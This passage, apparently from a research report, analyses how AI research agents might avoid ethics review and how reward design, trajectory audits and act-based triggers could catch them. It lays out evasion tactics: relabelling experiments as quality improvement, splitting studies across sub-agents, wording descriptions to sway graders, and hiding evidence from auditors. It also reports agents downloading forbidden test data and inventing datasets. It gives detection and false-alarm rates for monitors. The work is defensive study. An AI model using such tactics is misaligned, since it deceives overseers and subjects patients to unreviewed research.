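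A larger unit of review has drawbacks too. People will disagree about where one question ends and the next begins, and an agent could make its questions artificially narrow, such as "which wording works at clinic 7?" Reviewers could test for this by asking whether the agent would still run that project if the other clinics' results were unavailable. Separate studies that keep using the same patients may also need a joint check, because their risks can add up even when their questions are unrelated. But reviewing whole studies doesn't always mean more work. The hospital's board would receive one application instead of 12, and could approve the two milder reminders for every clinic at once.

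## How far do experts agree on which studies need review?

Two reviewers can disagree about whether a study needs ethics review even when both see the whole study. This matters for training because a developer can reward an agent for correct escalation only if somebody has labelled each training project correctly. Those labels have to come from people, or from models that learned from people. The evidence in this section comes from board members, researchers and hospital staff who decided whether studies needed review, not from AI agents.

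### One study, many boards

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports how the boards of 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) handled the same observational study. One site exempted the study, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky.

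Two of these sites picked at random would have treated the study differently about 44% of the time, but most of the disagreement was about how closely to review it. An agent only has to decide whether to stop and ask, and 42 of the 43 sites agreed that the study needed review. Green and colleagues thought the one exemption was a mistake.

Ethics boards don't always agree on whether a study needs review. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* (Thompson, Kass and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient safety study at five hospitals, in which researchers watched heart operations and interviewed staff about hazards. The boards' responses ranged from exempting the study to reviewing it in full committee and requiring verbal consent from patients and operating room staff. Approval took between six weeks and six months.

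Better paperwork may make review boards more consistent. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals recorded problems during their shifts. Twelve hospitals used expedited review and two used the full board. One of the 12 accepted the approval of the coordinating centre's board. The centre had given every hospital the same protocol and a template application, which Patel and colleagues credit for some of the consistency. If they are right, part of the disagreement elsewhere comes from how researchers describe a study rather than from the boards' standards. An agent could then get consistent answers from many reviewers by giving them all the same misleading description.

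In all three studies, the researchers had already decided to submit their projects to a board, so the results provide little evidence about projects that people might not submit at all.

Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked boards' decisions on 313 approved protocols against the official flow charts. For the 140 that had gone to a full board, the charts gave the same level of review 97.8% of the time. This is good evidence that boards rarely give a study more review than the rules require. The result can't show how often they give too little, because those mistakes would be among the exempt and expedited studies.

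### The same scenarios, different professions

Experts agree much less about quality improvement. In 2002, Peter Lindenauer, a doctor at Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts, and his colleagues published a survey about six versions of a project to improve heart attack care. They surveyed quality officers at large teaching hospitals, the chairs of those hospitals' ethics boards, and editors of US medical journals.

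In one scenario, a hospital adopted a national guideline, then checked the results by reading charts and telephoning patients. Of the board chairs, 47% thought this needed board review, as did 66% of the editors and 20% of the quality officers. The quality officers were less likely than the chairs to want review in five of the six scenarios. On three scenarios, the officer and the chair at the same hospital agreed 44% to 52% of the time, about as often as if both had answered at random.

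Self-interest may partly explain this, since quality officers have projects to run, but it doesn't explain why the chairs split almost evenly. Two chairs picked at random would have disagreed about the guideline project about half the time, and there is no independent way to tell which of them was right. The survey is old, but the 2018 revision of the Common Rule kept the core definition of research that they disagreed about.

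Later evidence suggests that most hospitals settle the question without an ethics board. Taylor, Pronovost and colleagues (2010), in *The Ethical Review of Health Care Quality Improvement Initiatives*, surveyed hospital chief executives. Of those who replied, 71% said someone in the organisation always reviewed quality improvement projects before they began, but only 23% said projects routinely went to an ethics board. Only 5% replied, so the exact percentages are unreliable. A smaller survey of quality improvement staff, with a 25% response rate, also found that only a minority sent projects to a board.

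### Researchers who decide for themselves

Researchers on two recent AI papers arrived at "no review needed" in different ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests how well language models plan experiments, and two unpaid labmates assessed the model outputs. The researchers considered formal ethics review unnecessary and didn't seek it. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers asked doctors to choose between two recommendations for invented patients. They took the survey to Harvard Medical School's review board, which determined that it wasn't human subjects research.

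Both conclusions may well be right, but a developer collecting training labels should prefer the Harvard one because it came from people with no stake in the answer. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* give the same reason for recommending that investigators not have the authority to exempt their own research.

Some universities do let researchers decide the earlier question of whether their project is human subjects research at all. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) is a form for this purpose, and researchers don't normally send it to the university's review office. This saves time, but the office has no routine way to find out how often researchers decide wrongly.

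The best test of researchers' decisions about their own studies is a pilot study of an online form, or "wizard", that asks researchers questions and then decides whether their study is exempt. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, researchers at 10 universities put 542 studies through the form between 2014 and 2017, and each university's board independently judged the same studies. The form took researchers less than 15 minutes on average.

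The wizard reached a decision on 264 studies and agreed with the board on 81% of them. At least 10 disagreements arose because a university had stricter rules than the regulations require, and up to 23 because researchers misunderstood the exempt categories. The wizard's developers think agreement might have been as high as 94% without these disagreements.

The 81% figure is more useful for training an agent. The higher figure estimates how well the wizard would work if researchers always gave it correct answers, but an agent can also misunderstand a category or deliberately misread it. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) also warns that every response must be accurate for the tool to reach the right result.

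The 81% covers only the 264 easier studies out of 542. The wizard set aside about 30% of the 542 because of possible complications, such as research on children or by teachers on their own students. It set aside another 120 because the answers suggested that researchers were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". Only about 214 of the 542, or 39%, ended with a decision that matched the board's. Setting the harder studies aside was sensible, and the developers have since made the wizard exclude more kinds, including studies that collect sensitive information along with people's identities. But an agent trained only on the 264 easier studies would get no practice with the cases where researchers seemed to struggle with the two definitions, which give people the most trouble.

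### Research that boards never see

The VA's audits seem to suggest that little research has gone ahead without the review it needed, even though disagreement this wide among experts would make a fair amount likely. VA compliance officers check about a third of active research protocols each year, and in about 53,000 audits they found five studies that had gone ahead without a required approval. Tsan and Puglisi (2023), in *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, counted four between 2010 and 2021, all of them by 2012. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, found one more, in 2023.

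This is an impressive record for studies that the VA knew were research. But a department that labels a study as quality improvement may never create a research protocol to audit. Tsan and Puglisi treated their own analysis as quality assurance that needed no board approval. They were probably right, because they collected no information that identified anyone, but an audit of research protocols might have missed their project.

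The published counts also don't include studies that someone wrongly declared exempt. The opportunity for such mistakes has grown, since the exempt share of the VA's active protocols rose from 6.1% in 2016 to 21.9% in 2024.

Asking scientists directly gives a higher figure. In *Scientists behaving badly* (2005), Martinson, Anderson and de Vries surveyed 3,247 US scientists with federal health research funding about their conduct over the previous three years. Only 0.3% admitted ignoring major aspects of the requirements for research on people, but 7.6% admitted circumventing minor ones. The true rates could well be higher, because some people won't admit misconduct even anonymously, and some of those surveyed don't study people and so had no such rules to break. But circumventing "minor aspects" could mean submitting a form late just as easily as relabelling a study.

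Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argued in *The IRB Paradox* (2005) that boards can cause some of this themselves. Drawing on research about fairness in organisations, they suggest that researchers who feel unjustly treated by a board may start to deceive it, and that the board will rarely notice. Overzealous review could therefore leave participants less protected. This is plausible, and a researcher whose study waited six months for approval while another hospital exempted it would have some reason to feel unfairly treated. But we can't tell from Martinson and colleagues' percentages whether unfairness was the cause, and people also break rules they consider fair.

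Boards may sometimes cooperate in the avoidance. In *Many quality improvement studies are research needing IRB review* (2005), Lindenauer describes a "don't ask, don't tell" arrangement, in which quality officers keep quiet to avoid delays and boards don't press them for fear of extra work. This is one doctor's impression, but it fits the survey results. An AI agent could also learn to avoid review, even without resentment, because a slow board makes referral less rewarding and a board that never asks makes avoidance less likely to be caught.

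### What disagreement does to the reward

Suppose a developer trains an agent on Lindenauer's guideline project, using the invented rewards from the earlier example. The agent gets 10 for the project without review or 6 with it. It gets 3 more for a correct decision about review, and loses 17 for a missed review or 2 for a needless referral. The agent always describes the project honestly, and each attempt goes to one grader picked at random from a single profession.

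If a share *p* of the graders think the project needs review, the average rewards are

refer: 6 + 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4 + 5*p*

go ahead: 10 + 3(1 − *p*) − 17*p* = 13 − 20*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.36. Below that, the agent does better by going ahead.

| Who grades | Share who want review | Average for referring | Average for going ahead | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors | 66% | 7.3 | −0.2 | Refer |
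| Board chairs | 47% | 6.35 | 3.6 | Refer |
| Quality officers | 20% | 5 | 9 | Go ahead |

The project, the rewards and the agent's honesty are the same in every row, but the agent learns the opposite behaviour when quality officers grade it. A hospital that builds its own agent might well ask them to grade it, since they know its projects best. With these graders, the penalty for a missed review would have to exceed 37, more than double its current level, before referral earned the agent more reward. The agent would then also refer many more harmless projects.

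The agent can also change the share of graders who want review without lying. Suppose 45% want review when a description opens with the random assignment. Only 30% do when it opens with the clinics' need to fill appointments and mentions the random assignment in the last line. Referral scores higher with the first wording (6.25 against 4), and going ahead scores higher with the second (7 against 5.5). Training would favour the second wording, and some competent reviewer would support each decision to go ahead.

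The usual test scores might not reveal this drift. Imagine 100 test projects, of which 80 are clear and 20 split the graders evenly. An agent that gets all the clear ones right and refers all 20 disputed ones for review will score about 90%, because the graders will agree with about 10 of those referrals. If later training teaches it to take the most lenient reading of every disputed case and refer none of them, it will still score about 90%.

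Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. If 53% of board chairs say that a project needs no review, the vote records only a "no", and the agent learns to treat the project as if it clearly needed no review.

### Telling clear cases from borderline ones

Many projects aren't disputed. Glavinovic, Hingwala and Harris (2022), in *Quality Improvement in Canadian Nephrology*, sort invented kidney-care projects by whether they need ethics approval. They say a project that contacts clinics to list which quality measures they use, and collects no patient data, doesn't need approval. They would send an ethics board a grant-funded trial that randomises dialysis patients between two medicines for keeping their catheters clear, even though both medicines are already in routine use.

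In their harder case, a hospital standardises iron infusions according to current practice, compares blood results before and after, and might publish the findings. They think this is probably quality improvement but advise checking with the local board, because some Canadian institutions could require approval if the findings might be published. All 16 academic institutions whose rules they could find recommend contacting the ethics office.

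A developer could find the borderline cases by giving several reviewers all the facts about each project and having them label it separately. Two reviewers aren't enough, because on a project that splits board chairs 47 to 53, two chairs would agree half the time by chance, while five would all agree only about 6% of the time. The reviewers should also come from different institutions, or they may agree only because they follow the same local policy. HHS says there are no validated measures of how well boards work, and the US Government Accountability Office has suggested using mock protocols to measure this. Sending the same mock protocols to many boards would also show developers which labels they can trust.

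When reviewers agree, the developer can use their answer as the label, but when they disagree, the correct label is "ask for a determination". Asking for one doesn't have to mean a full review. Jacqueline Byers, a nursing professor interviewed alongside Lindenauer in 2005, described a subcommittee at her institution that handles quality improvement proposals and can declare them exempt without involving the full board.

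In the borderline version of the hospital example, the agent randomly assigns patients to one of two polite reminders already in use. If it does this without asking, the grader should mark that wrong, even if a board would have said no review was needed.

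## What does an audit of the whole research record catch?

A grader has to find out what an agent did before marking it wrong for not asking. The agent's description may leave out the random assignment, so an auditor has to start from the trajectory, the full record of a run (plans, messages, tool calls, data obtained and outputs). A trajectory audit compares that record, usually after the run, with what the agent declared or what a board approved.

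Nobody seems to have tested whether such an audit catches missed ethics reviews. The procedure below is adapted from investigations of human researchers and from audits that look for scientific errors in AI research.

### The audit, step by step

1. **Rebuild what the agent did.** The auditor works from the messages sent, the code that ran and the files the agent opened, and reads the agent's own summary last.
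2. **Group the steps that serve one question.** The unit of review is the whole study, so 12 clinic projects that test the same reminders go into one group.
3. **Apply the triggers to the group.** The auditor asks HHS's four questions about the combined work, not about each step.
4. **Compare the group with what was declared or approved.** The auditor looks for a determination or an approval, then checks that it describes the same people, data and procedures.

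Existing systems do parts of this. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads an agent's run segment by segment and keeps a notebook of goals, constraints and results. The model flags possible violations and must cite the lines that support each one. A second model, from another developer, then checks those flags and searches for anything the first one missed. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, includes a live auditor that compares the agent's runs and code edits with the approved plan. If the goal has changed, the auditor looks for evidence or a human instruction that justifies the change. That check would suit a case where a board approves a polite reminder and the agent then makes its reminders more frightening each week.

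An audit should report both whether the work needed review under the triggers and whether its approval covered it, because the answers can differ. All eleven Bristol papers cited a decision that didn't properly cover them, yet the panel thought none had needed further review.

### Auditing the hospital agent

The hospital agent's work order reads "improve reminder wording at 12 clinics". In the code, the auditor finds a function that randomly picks one of three texts for each of 6,000 patients, and confirms from the message log that about 2,000 patients got each text. The record also contains the social media searches and the draft paper.

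The auditor groups these steps because they all help to answer one question. Together they meet the triggers, as the earlier analysis of the four questions showed. The only declaration on file is the work order, which omits the random assignment and the profiles. The auditor concludes that the agent ran a study that needed review without asking for it, under a description that hid why the study needed review.

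Some signs in the record point to relabelling and others to splitting, but each could have an innocent explanation:

| Sign in the record | Points to | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Code that picks each patient's wording at random | Relabelling | The code only spreads messages over the day |
| A drafted paper with a general conclusion | Relabelling | The clinics asked for an account of their service |
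| The same hypothesis in 12 clinic projects | Splitting | The clinics have the same problem and copied a plan |
| Results from all 12 projects in one file | Splitting | Managers wanted total attendance for a budget |
| A list of non-responders passed to a sub-agent that searches the web | Splitting | Staff needed to correct old phone numbers |

A sign of relabelled or split research is more useful to auditors if the agent can't easily avoid leaving it. If the agent learns that auditors look for papers, it can stop drafting them, and it can reword a hypothesis 12 ways. Random assignment is harder to give up, because the agent would have a much weaker comparison without it. Pooled data is probably the best sign of splitting, because no single clinic has enough patients to answer the question.

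### One approval number in Marseille

The fullest example of this kind of audit for research done by people covers the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection, a large infectious disease research hospital in Marseille. It became famous in 2020 for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19.

Under French law, researchers need prior approval from an independent regional committee if they take samples or give treatments beyond ordinary care, for example by swabbing healthy volunteers. Research that only analyses data or samples left over from care doesn't need this approval. The institute also had its own local ethics committee, whose opinion could not replace the regional committee's approval.

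The audit started with 17 studies of homeless people in Marseille that spanned a decade and listed the same approval number. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates research misconduct, described them in August 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS flags nearly 50 papers by controversial French COVID researcher*. Frank, Florens and colleagues (2023), in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals*, then searched Google Scholar for the institute's other approval numbers. One of them, 09-022, appeared in 248 papers over 12 years. Those papers covered stool, urine, vaginal secretions and surgical samples from adults and children in France, Senegal, Niger, Gabon, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. In all, the team listed 456 papers with possible ethical or legal problems, including 39 that gave no approval number.

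Repeating an approval number isn't wrong in itself, since one approved study can produce many papers. The team also had only an outline of the document behind 09-022, so it could group the papers but couldn't properly compare them with the approval. By the time the study came out, 19 of the 85 journals the team had contacted had replied.

The team filled much of that gap three years later with *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026). They screened 2,674 of the institute's publications and found 1,807 that reported research on people. Of these, 871 seemed to break French law or ethical requirements. The team dropped 18 after journals investigated and cleared them, leaving 853.

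Those 853 papers cited 68 different approvals, and the team obtained 23 of them, partly through France's procedure for public access to official documents. The 23 approvals accounted for 374 papers. At least 304 of those papers (81%) described sampling or procedures that the cited approval did not cover, although the same article elsewhere gives the figure as 283 (76%).

The document for approval 09-022 allowed researchers to grow bacteria from stool samples already held in a Marseille hospital laboratory, but excluded collecting samples for research. By 2026, 258 papers had cited the approval, including 23 that reported vaginal swabs and 13 that reported urine samples. The team judged that at least 235 papers fell outside the approval, 15 might fit, and 8 were too vague to tell. Other approvals were cited for even less related research. Eighteen unrelated studies, including one on tuberculosis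 screening, cited the approval for a trial of insecticide-treated clothing against body lice.

### Did the Marseille papers need approval at all?

The institute's defenders say that most of them did not. *Scientific Journals Can Be Misled by Unjustified Ethical Alerts* (2024) counts only seven of the original 248 papers as involving people in the legal sense. It says the other 241 reused samples from ordinary care or from earlier studies with their own approvals, and 223 of those papers described newly discovered bacteria. On this account, 09-022 was an optional opinion from the local committee confirming that the law allowed such work, so any number of papers could cite it.

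An earlier version of the defence, *The Specific Legislation Governing Secondary Research on Biological Samples Invalidates the Accusations* (2024), counted eight studies on people instead of seven. It also objected that the 2023 study had judged 09-022 by the form for an unrelated project on self-medication. That criticism of the original audit was fair, but it no longer applied once the team had the real document.

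The legal distinction is sound, and the accusers accept it. Describing a bacterium from a stored sample puts nobody at new risk, and most of the 248 papers may well have needed no regional approval. A mismatch between a paper and the approval it cites doesn't prove that nobody approved the sampling, because an earlier study may have had its own approval. The follow-up did not assess whether approvals from outside France were valid, although 124 of the papers citing 09-022 reported sampling abroad.

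But the defence doesn't make the ethics statements correct. A paper on vaginal swabs that cited an approval for stored stool cited the wrong document, whether or not the study needed approval. The follow-up also found 100 papers citing 09-022 that clearly reported stool from healthy people. Healthy people rarely give stool samples as part of their care, so somebody probably collected these for research.

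Official reports give better evidence that some studies did need approval. The defenders rely on an inspection by the French government's social affairs inspectorate, which examined 140 of the institute's studies and found that all but 19 fell outside the scope of the law on research involving people. According to Frank and colleagues' follow-up, the same inspection criticised the local committee's independence and found that the committee's form included neither the study protocol nor the patients' condition. The committee was therefore in much the same position as a grader who sees only a work order.

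A report commissioned by Aix-Marseille University on eight papers found that six lacked a required regional approval, a seventh had no informed consent, and the eighth cited the wrong decision. Journals have retracted all eight. In 2025 France's national body for evaluating research identified dozens of papers that had used human samples without proper review or without consent. By the follow-up's own count, at least 78 papers describing prospective studies, in which researchers collect new data or samples, appear not to comply with French law.

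By April 2026, journals had retracted 64 of the institute's papers and attached expressions of concern to 270. An expression of concern warns readers about an unresolved problem but does not confirm a violation.

The defence rebuts the claim that 248 papers under one number are 248 unapproved studies on people. It doesn't clear the institute, because official bodies found studies that lacked the approval they needed. The total number of such studies is still unknown.

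The local committee had required a regional committee's approval for a study that took rectal and vaginal swabs from the institute's own students. According to the French medicines agency, the original document stated this condition, but the copy that the institute supplied read like a final approval. An auditor who relied on the copy would have passed the study. Approvals for an AI agent's work should therefore be kept in a register that the agent can read but not edit.

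### What auditors find in AI research logs

The Marseille audit has taken about five years, much of it spent obtaining documents and waiting for journals. An auditor could get most of the facts at once from an AI agent's log. Several experiments have tested how much this helps, but all of them measured scientific errors rather than missed ethics review.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. They looked for four faults, such as running several experiments and reporting only the one with the best test score. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, adding some faults by hand. They then used a language model to judge the projects, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

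| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper, which makes sense because a paper seldom mentions the experiments its author left out. Both systems also sometimes invented a dataset or used only part of the one supplied, and their papers didn't always disclose this. In one run, the reason was faster prototyping, according to the logs. A work order that omits random assignment also leaves out the decisive fact, so seeing the logs would probably help ethics audits too.

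The auditor in that study was a 2025 model, and newer models do much better when the record is well organised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every query, result and version of the code at a numbered checkpoint. They took 50 claims from its report on variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor looking for the altered claims scored 96.5% with the checkpoints and 26.8% with the report alone, on a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right.

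The same auditing model did worse on the records of two other research systems, even when those records contained the evidence. In one case, the researchers had removed the report's warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this. The logs contained the relevant facts, but in separate experiments that nothing linked. A study split among sub-agents would leave that kind of record, with the private list of names in one place and the web search in another.

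Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question. In the group with the audit agent, 14 of 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. With four people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that giving reviewers the code isn't enough for them to find such errors.

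In the most relevant result, which was unplanned, an audit agent discovered that the research system had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the system's web access and repeated the work. The audit caught a real violation, although the rule was about fair testing and no patients were involved.

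Siow and colleagues tested their auditor on the longest records. Experts marked the violations in 60 real runs, which averaged about 800 steps. The auditor found 83% of these violations, and 87% of what it flagged was correct. It looks for 14 types of violation, from invented citations to tampering with a score, but skipping ethics review isn't one of them. The closest type is breaking an explicit constraint, which might catch an agent that had been told to consult an ethics board, provided the auditor recognised that the instruction applied. The team also excluded studies that needed human participants when it built open-ended research tasks from published papers.

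One reason to expect lower scores on ethics is that a missed review may leave no contradiction in the record. Many scientific errors do leave one. In one of the altered claims, for example, the report gave 58.7% where the data gave 44.3%. When a review is missed, every line of the record can be accurate, so the auditor has to know that there should have been a referral.

### What the record leaves out

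An audit can't catch research activity that nobody recorded. The hospital agent might ask a receptionist to phone the patients who ignored their reminders and note their reasons. Unless the receptionist keeps those notes where the auditor can see them, the record will contain the request but not the interviews. The agent could also leave things out if it keeps its own log, so the software that runs its tools should write the log instead.

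Missing records are partly a design choice. Ding and colleagues found that few research systems release their execution traces, but they point out that the "Robot Scientist" projects of the 2000s recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form. Keeping such records was easier for those systems because they worked on narrow problems in yeast genetics.

Work spread over many runs is harder to audit. If the hospital starts a separate run for each clinic, the auditor has to compare 12 complete records before grouping the steps. A possible starting point is the tool in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), which arranged 103 papers from one automated research system by similarity of content and displayed weaknesses that recurred across them. The tool assesses the quality of papers, not their ethics, but a similar map of project plans would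 probably put the 12 reminder projects side by side. An agent could still prevent this by describing each project differently, so the auditor should also look for shared code, message texts and patients.

An auditor can't see the whole record when the work crosses organisations. A hospital's auditor can't open the logs of a company that sends messages on the hospital's behalf, just as Cornell's ethics board couldn't inspect Facebook's servers. The Marseille investigators could trace one approval through dozens of journals because researchers had printed its number in their papers. An agent's unpublished runs have no such number unless somebody assigns one.

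Reading the record also takes time. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on research agents whose claims outsiders can check, describes how independent evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs of one system, The AI Scientist, to work out what it had really been optimising. This took almost as much effort as doing the original research. Audit agents reduce this work, but somebody still has to check them.

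### Finding out too late

An audit after the run can stop a paper from being published, but it comes too late to stop the agent from sending a frightening message to 2,000 patients. It may not stop the next study either. Researchers submitted two more papers citing 09-022 after the French press had reported on the problem.

An auditor that works during the run can step in sooner, but it has less of the record to check. Siow and colleagues also built a live version of their auditor, which tells the agent about a violation so that the agent can correct it. In 60 matched pairs of runs, this cut the average number of violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4. In eight pairs, however, the run with the live auditor ended with more violations than the run without it. The live auditor had failed to detect 85% of the violations left in those eight runs. It used one model instead of two, and some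 violations became apparent only in the complete record.

That trade-off is worse for research on people. An agent can correct a misleading sentence in a draft at any time before release, so a late warning still helps. A warning protects patients only if it comes before the first message, when the record is shortest and a split study is hardest to recognise. At that point the hospital's auditor might have three texts and the assignment code, but no profile searches, pooled results or paper. The assignment code would be enough to catch this study, but not one that began with a harmless step.

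### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate audit can produce mostly false alarms if evasion is rare. Suppose a hospital network's agents complete 1,000 runs, and 20 of them evade review. If the audit catches 90% of evasions and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, it will flag 18 runs correctly and 49 wrongly. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for ethics review.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
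|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that evaded review | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged runs, only 18 (27%) are real evasions. The audit classifies 95% of all runs correctly, but innocent runs outnumber evasions 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the innocent runs produces more flags than all the evasions do. A clean result is more informative. It lowers the chance that a run is an evasion from 2% to about 0.2%.

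Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last two evasions. If the audit wrongly flagged 1% of innocent runs instead of 5%, it would flag about 28 runs, and 18 of them would be evasions. Luo and colleagues measured a detection rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 30% for the full record. At those rates, the audit would flag about 310 runs to find 16 evasions.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because staff have to check each flag. In the earlier reward example, relabelling stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeded 20%. If staff check all 67 flags and recognise every real evasion, that chance is 90%. If they have time for only ten, picked at random, it falls to 0.9 × 10/67, or about 13%, and relabelling is worthwhile again. They would need to check at least 15 flags to bring the chance above 20%.

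Checking a flag doesn't always show whether it was right. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an automated auditor raised 20 flags on computer code that counted as correct. Further tests found a discrepancy in two cases and none in nine, and the other nine could not be tested. The Marseille investigators likewise left papers on their list when a description was too vague to confirm or dismiss a concern. They cleared 18 papers, so at least 18 of the papers they listed were false alarms.

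A hospital can settle most flags more easily by showing its ethics reviewers the full record and asking whether the work needed review. It doesn't have to prove that the agent evaded anything. But board chairs would disagree about whether a flag on a project like Lindenauer's heart attack guideline was a false alarm.

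## How can triggers and rewards be written so that relabelling and splitting do not pay?

By the time an audit finds out what the hospital agent did, patients have already read the frightening message. Before that, the agent described its own project, decided that the description needed no review, and handed the pieces to sub-agents. A developer can change each of these steps, as well as when the reward arrives and how much the agent loses by asking for review. Nobody seems to have tested these changes on ethics review. The closest evidence on AI agents comes mostly from coding, where the usual danger is that an agent deletes a database.

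### Trigger review by what the agent does

The Common Rule's definition of research turns on purpose, and an agent can write down whatever purpose it likes. A developer can write the trigger around acts instead:

| Instead of asking | Ask whether the agent is about to |
|---|---|
| Is this project research? | Give some patients a different message from others, and record what they do next |
| Does it involve human subjects? | Question people, or contact anyone the service would not have contacted anyway |
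| Are the data identifiable? | Join the file to another source, or search the web for someone in it |

These triggers only determine when the agent has to ask the reviewers, who still use HHS's four questions, including purpose, to decide whether a project is research.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version for software. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions before they run. The classifier judges an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier examines the program, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. A hospital's version would examine the function that picks each patient's reminder, even if the agent had named it "scheduling".

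If the trigger for ethics review mentions only random assignment, the agent can avoid review by sending one text to patients with odd record numbers and another to the rest. A trigger that covers any use of different messages would catch this, but it would also catch Spanish translations and reminders that name different clinics, so the hospital will need exceptions.

Exceptions tend to grow broader. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let shell commands run without asking. For 5% of users the rule allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly equivalent. Auto mode ignores such broad rules. A hospital should likewise exempt translations and appointment details by name, because an exemption for "routine messaging" would cover the whole reminder experiment.

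### The cost in reviewers' time

Even with good exceptions, act-based triggers will send reviewers a lot of harmless work, so people who think boards already see too much have a fair complaint. The extra workload depends on how cases are screened before a person looks at them.

Anthropic's classifier starts with a quick filter, set to block when in doubt, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of those that go beyond what the user authorised. A slower second stage then checks again whatever the filter stopped. With both stages, the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of unauthorised ones.

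Suppose a hospital network got the same rates on 1,000 projects, 20 of which need review:

| Screening | Projects needing review that it finds | Harmless projects it sends to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | About 19 of 20 | About 83 |
| Quick filter, then slower check | About 17 of 20 | About 4 |

The filter alone finds two more studies but adds 79 harmless referrals. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, that is about 26 hours of work a year, which seems worthwhile to catch two studies that might each involve thousands of patients. If each referral requires a full application and takes somebody a day, the total is 79 days, and most hospitals would accept missing the two studies. So it's hard to say whether act-based triggers create too much work for reviewers without knowing how long a determination takes. The real rates could also be quite different, since these come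 from coding, and the miss rates are based on only 52 real cases.

Reviewers also get worse with repetition. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the classifier may be smaller in real work, since Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers weren't protecting their own files, but these limitations don't explain the decline as easily.

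Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans they see. Part of the difference must be that a plan gives people more to disagree with. Still, the difference is a reason to show reviewers one plan for the whole reminder study instead of asking them about individual messages.

### Let someone else decide, without the agent's argument

The software that runs the agent's tools should report what the agent does, and a person or model that had no part in the work should decide whether the work needs ethics review.

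That reviewer shouldn't start with the agent's justification. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from its classifier's input so that Claude's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic left in those messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on the test set of unauthorised actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions. In the hospital case, the reviewer would start with the network's original request, the reminder texts, the assignment code and a list of data sources, without a memo on why the project is quality improvement.

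A reviewer who checks the evidence can still accept a confident claim that contradicts it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge queried a database and found strong evidence that a data migration had succeeded, but ruled that it had failed because the judge had also read that an expert thought so. This is one example, and the claim came from a supposed expert, not from the agent under review. But a memo that cites an earlier "not research" determination would carry much the same authority.

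Removing the agent's argument also removes honest explanations, for example that random assignment is used only to spread messages over the day. As a reasonable compromise, the reviewer could record a provisional answer before reading the agent's reasons, then note what changed.

This remedy can still fail when the reviewer misreads an old permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier statement by the user as consent. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) did not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic has not found a change to the instructions that fixes this and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The Bristol papers similarly cited a real decision about something else. Determinations should therefore list the people, data and procedures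 they cover, so that the next reviewer can check new work against the list.

### Keep one record for the whole project

An agent can avoid a trigger on "different messages" by changing the message between runs. For example, it could send every patient a polite reminder in the first four clinics, a brief one in the next four, and a frightening one in the last four. Each run uses only one message, so none of them sets off the trigger.

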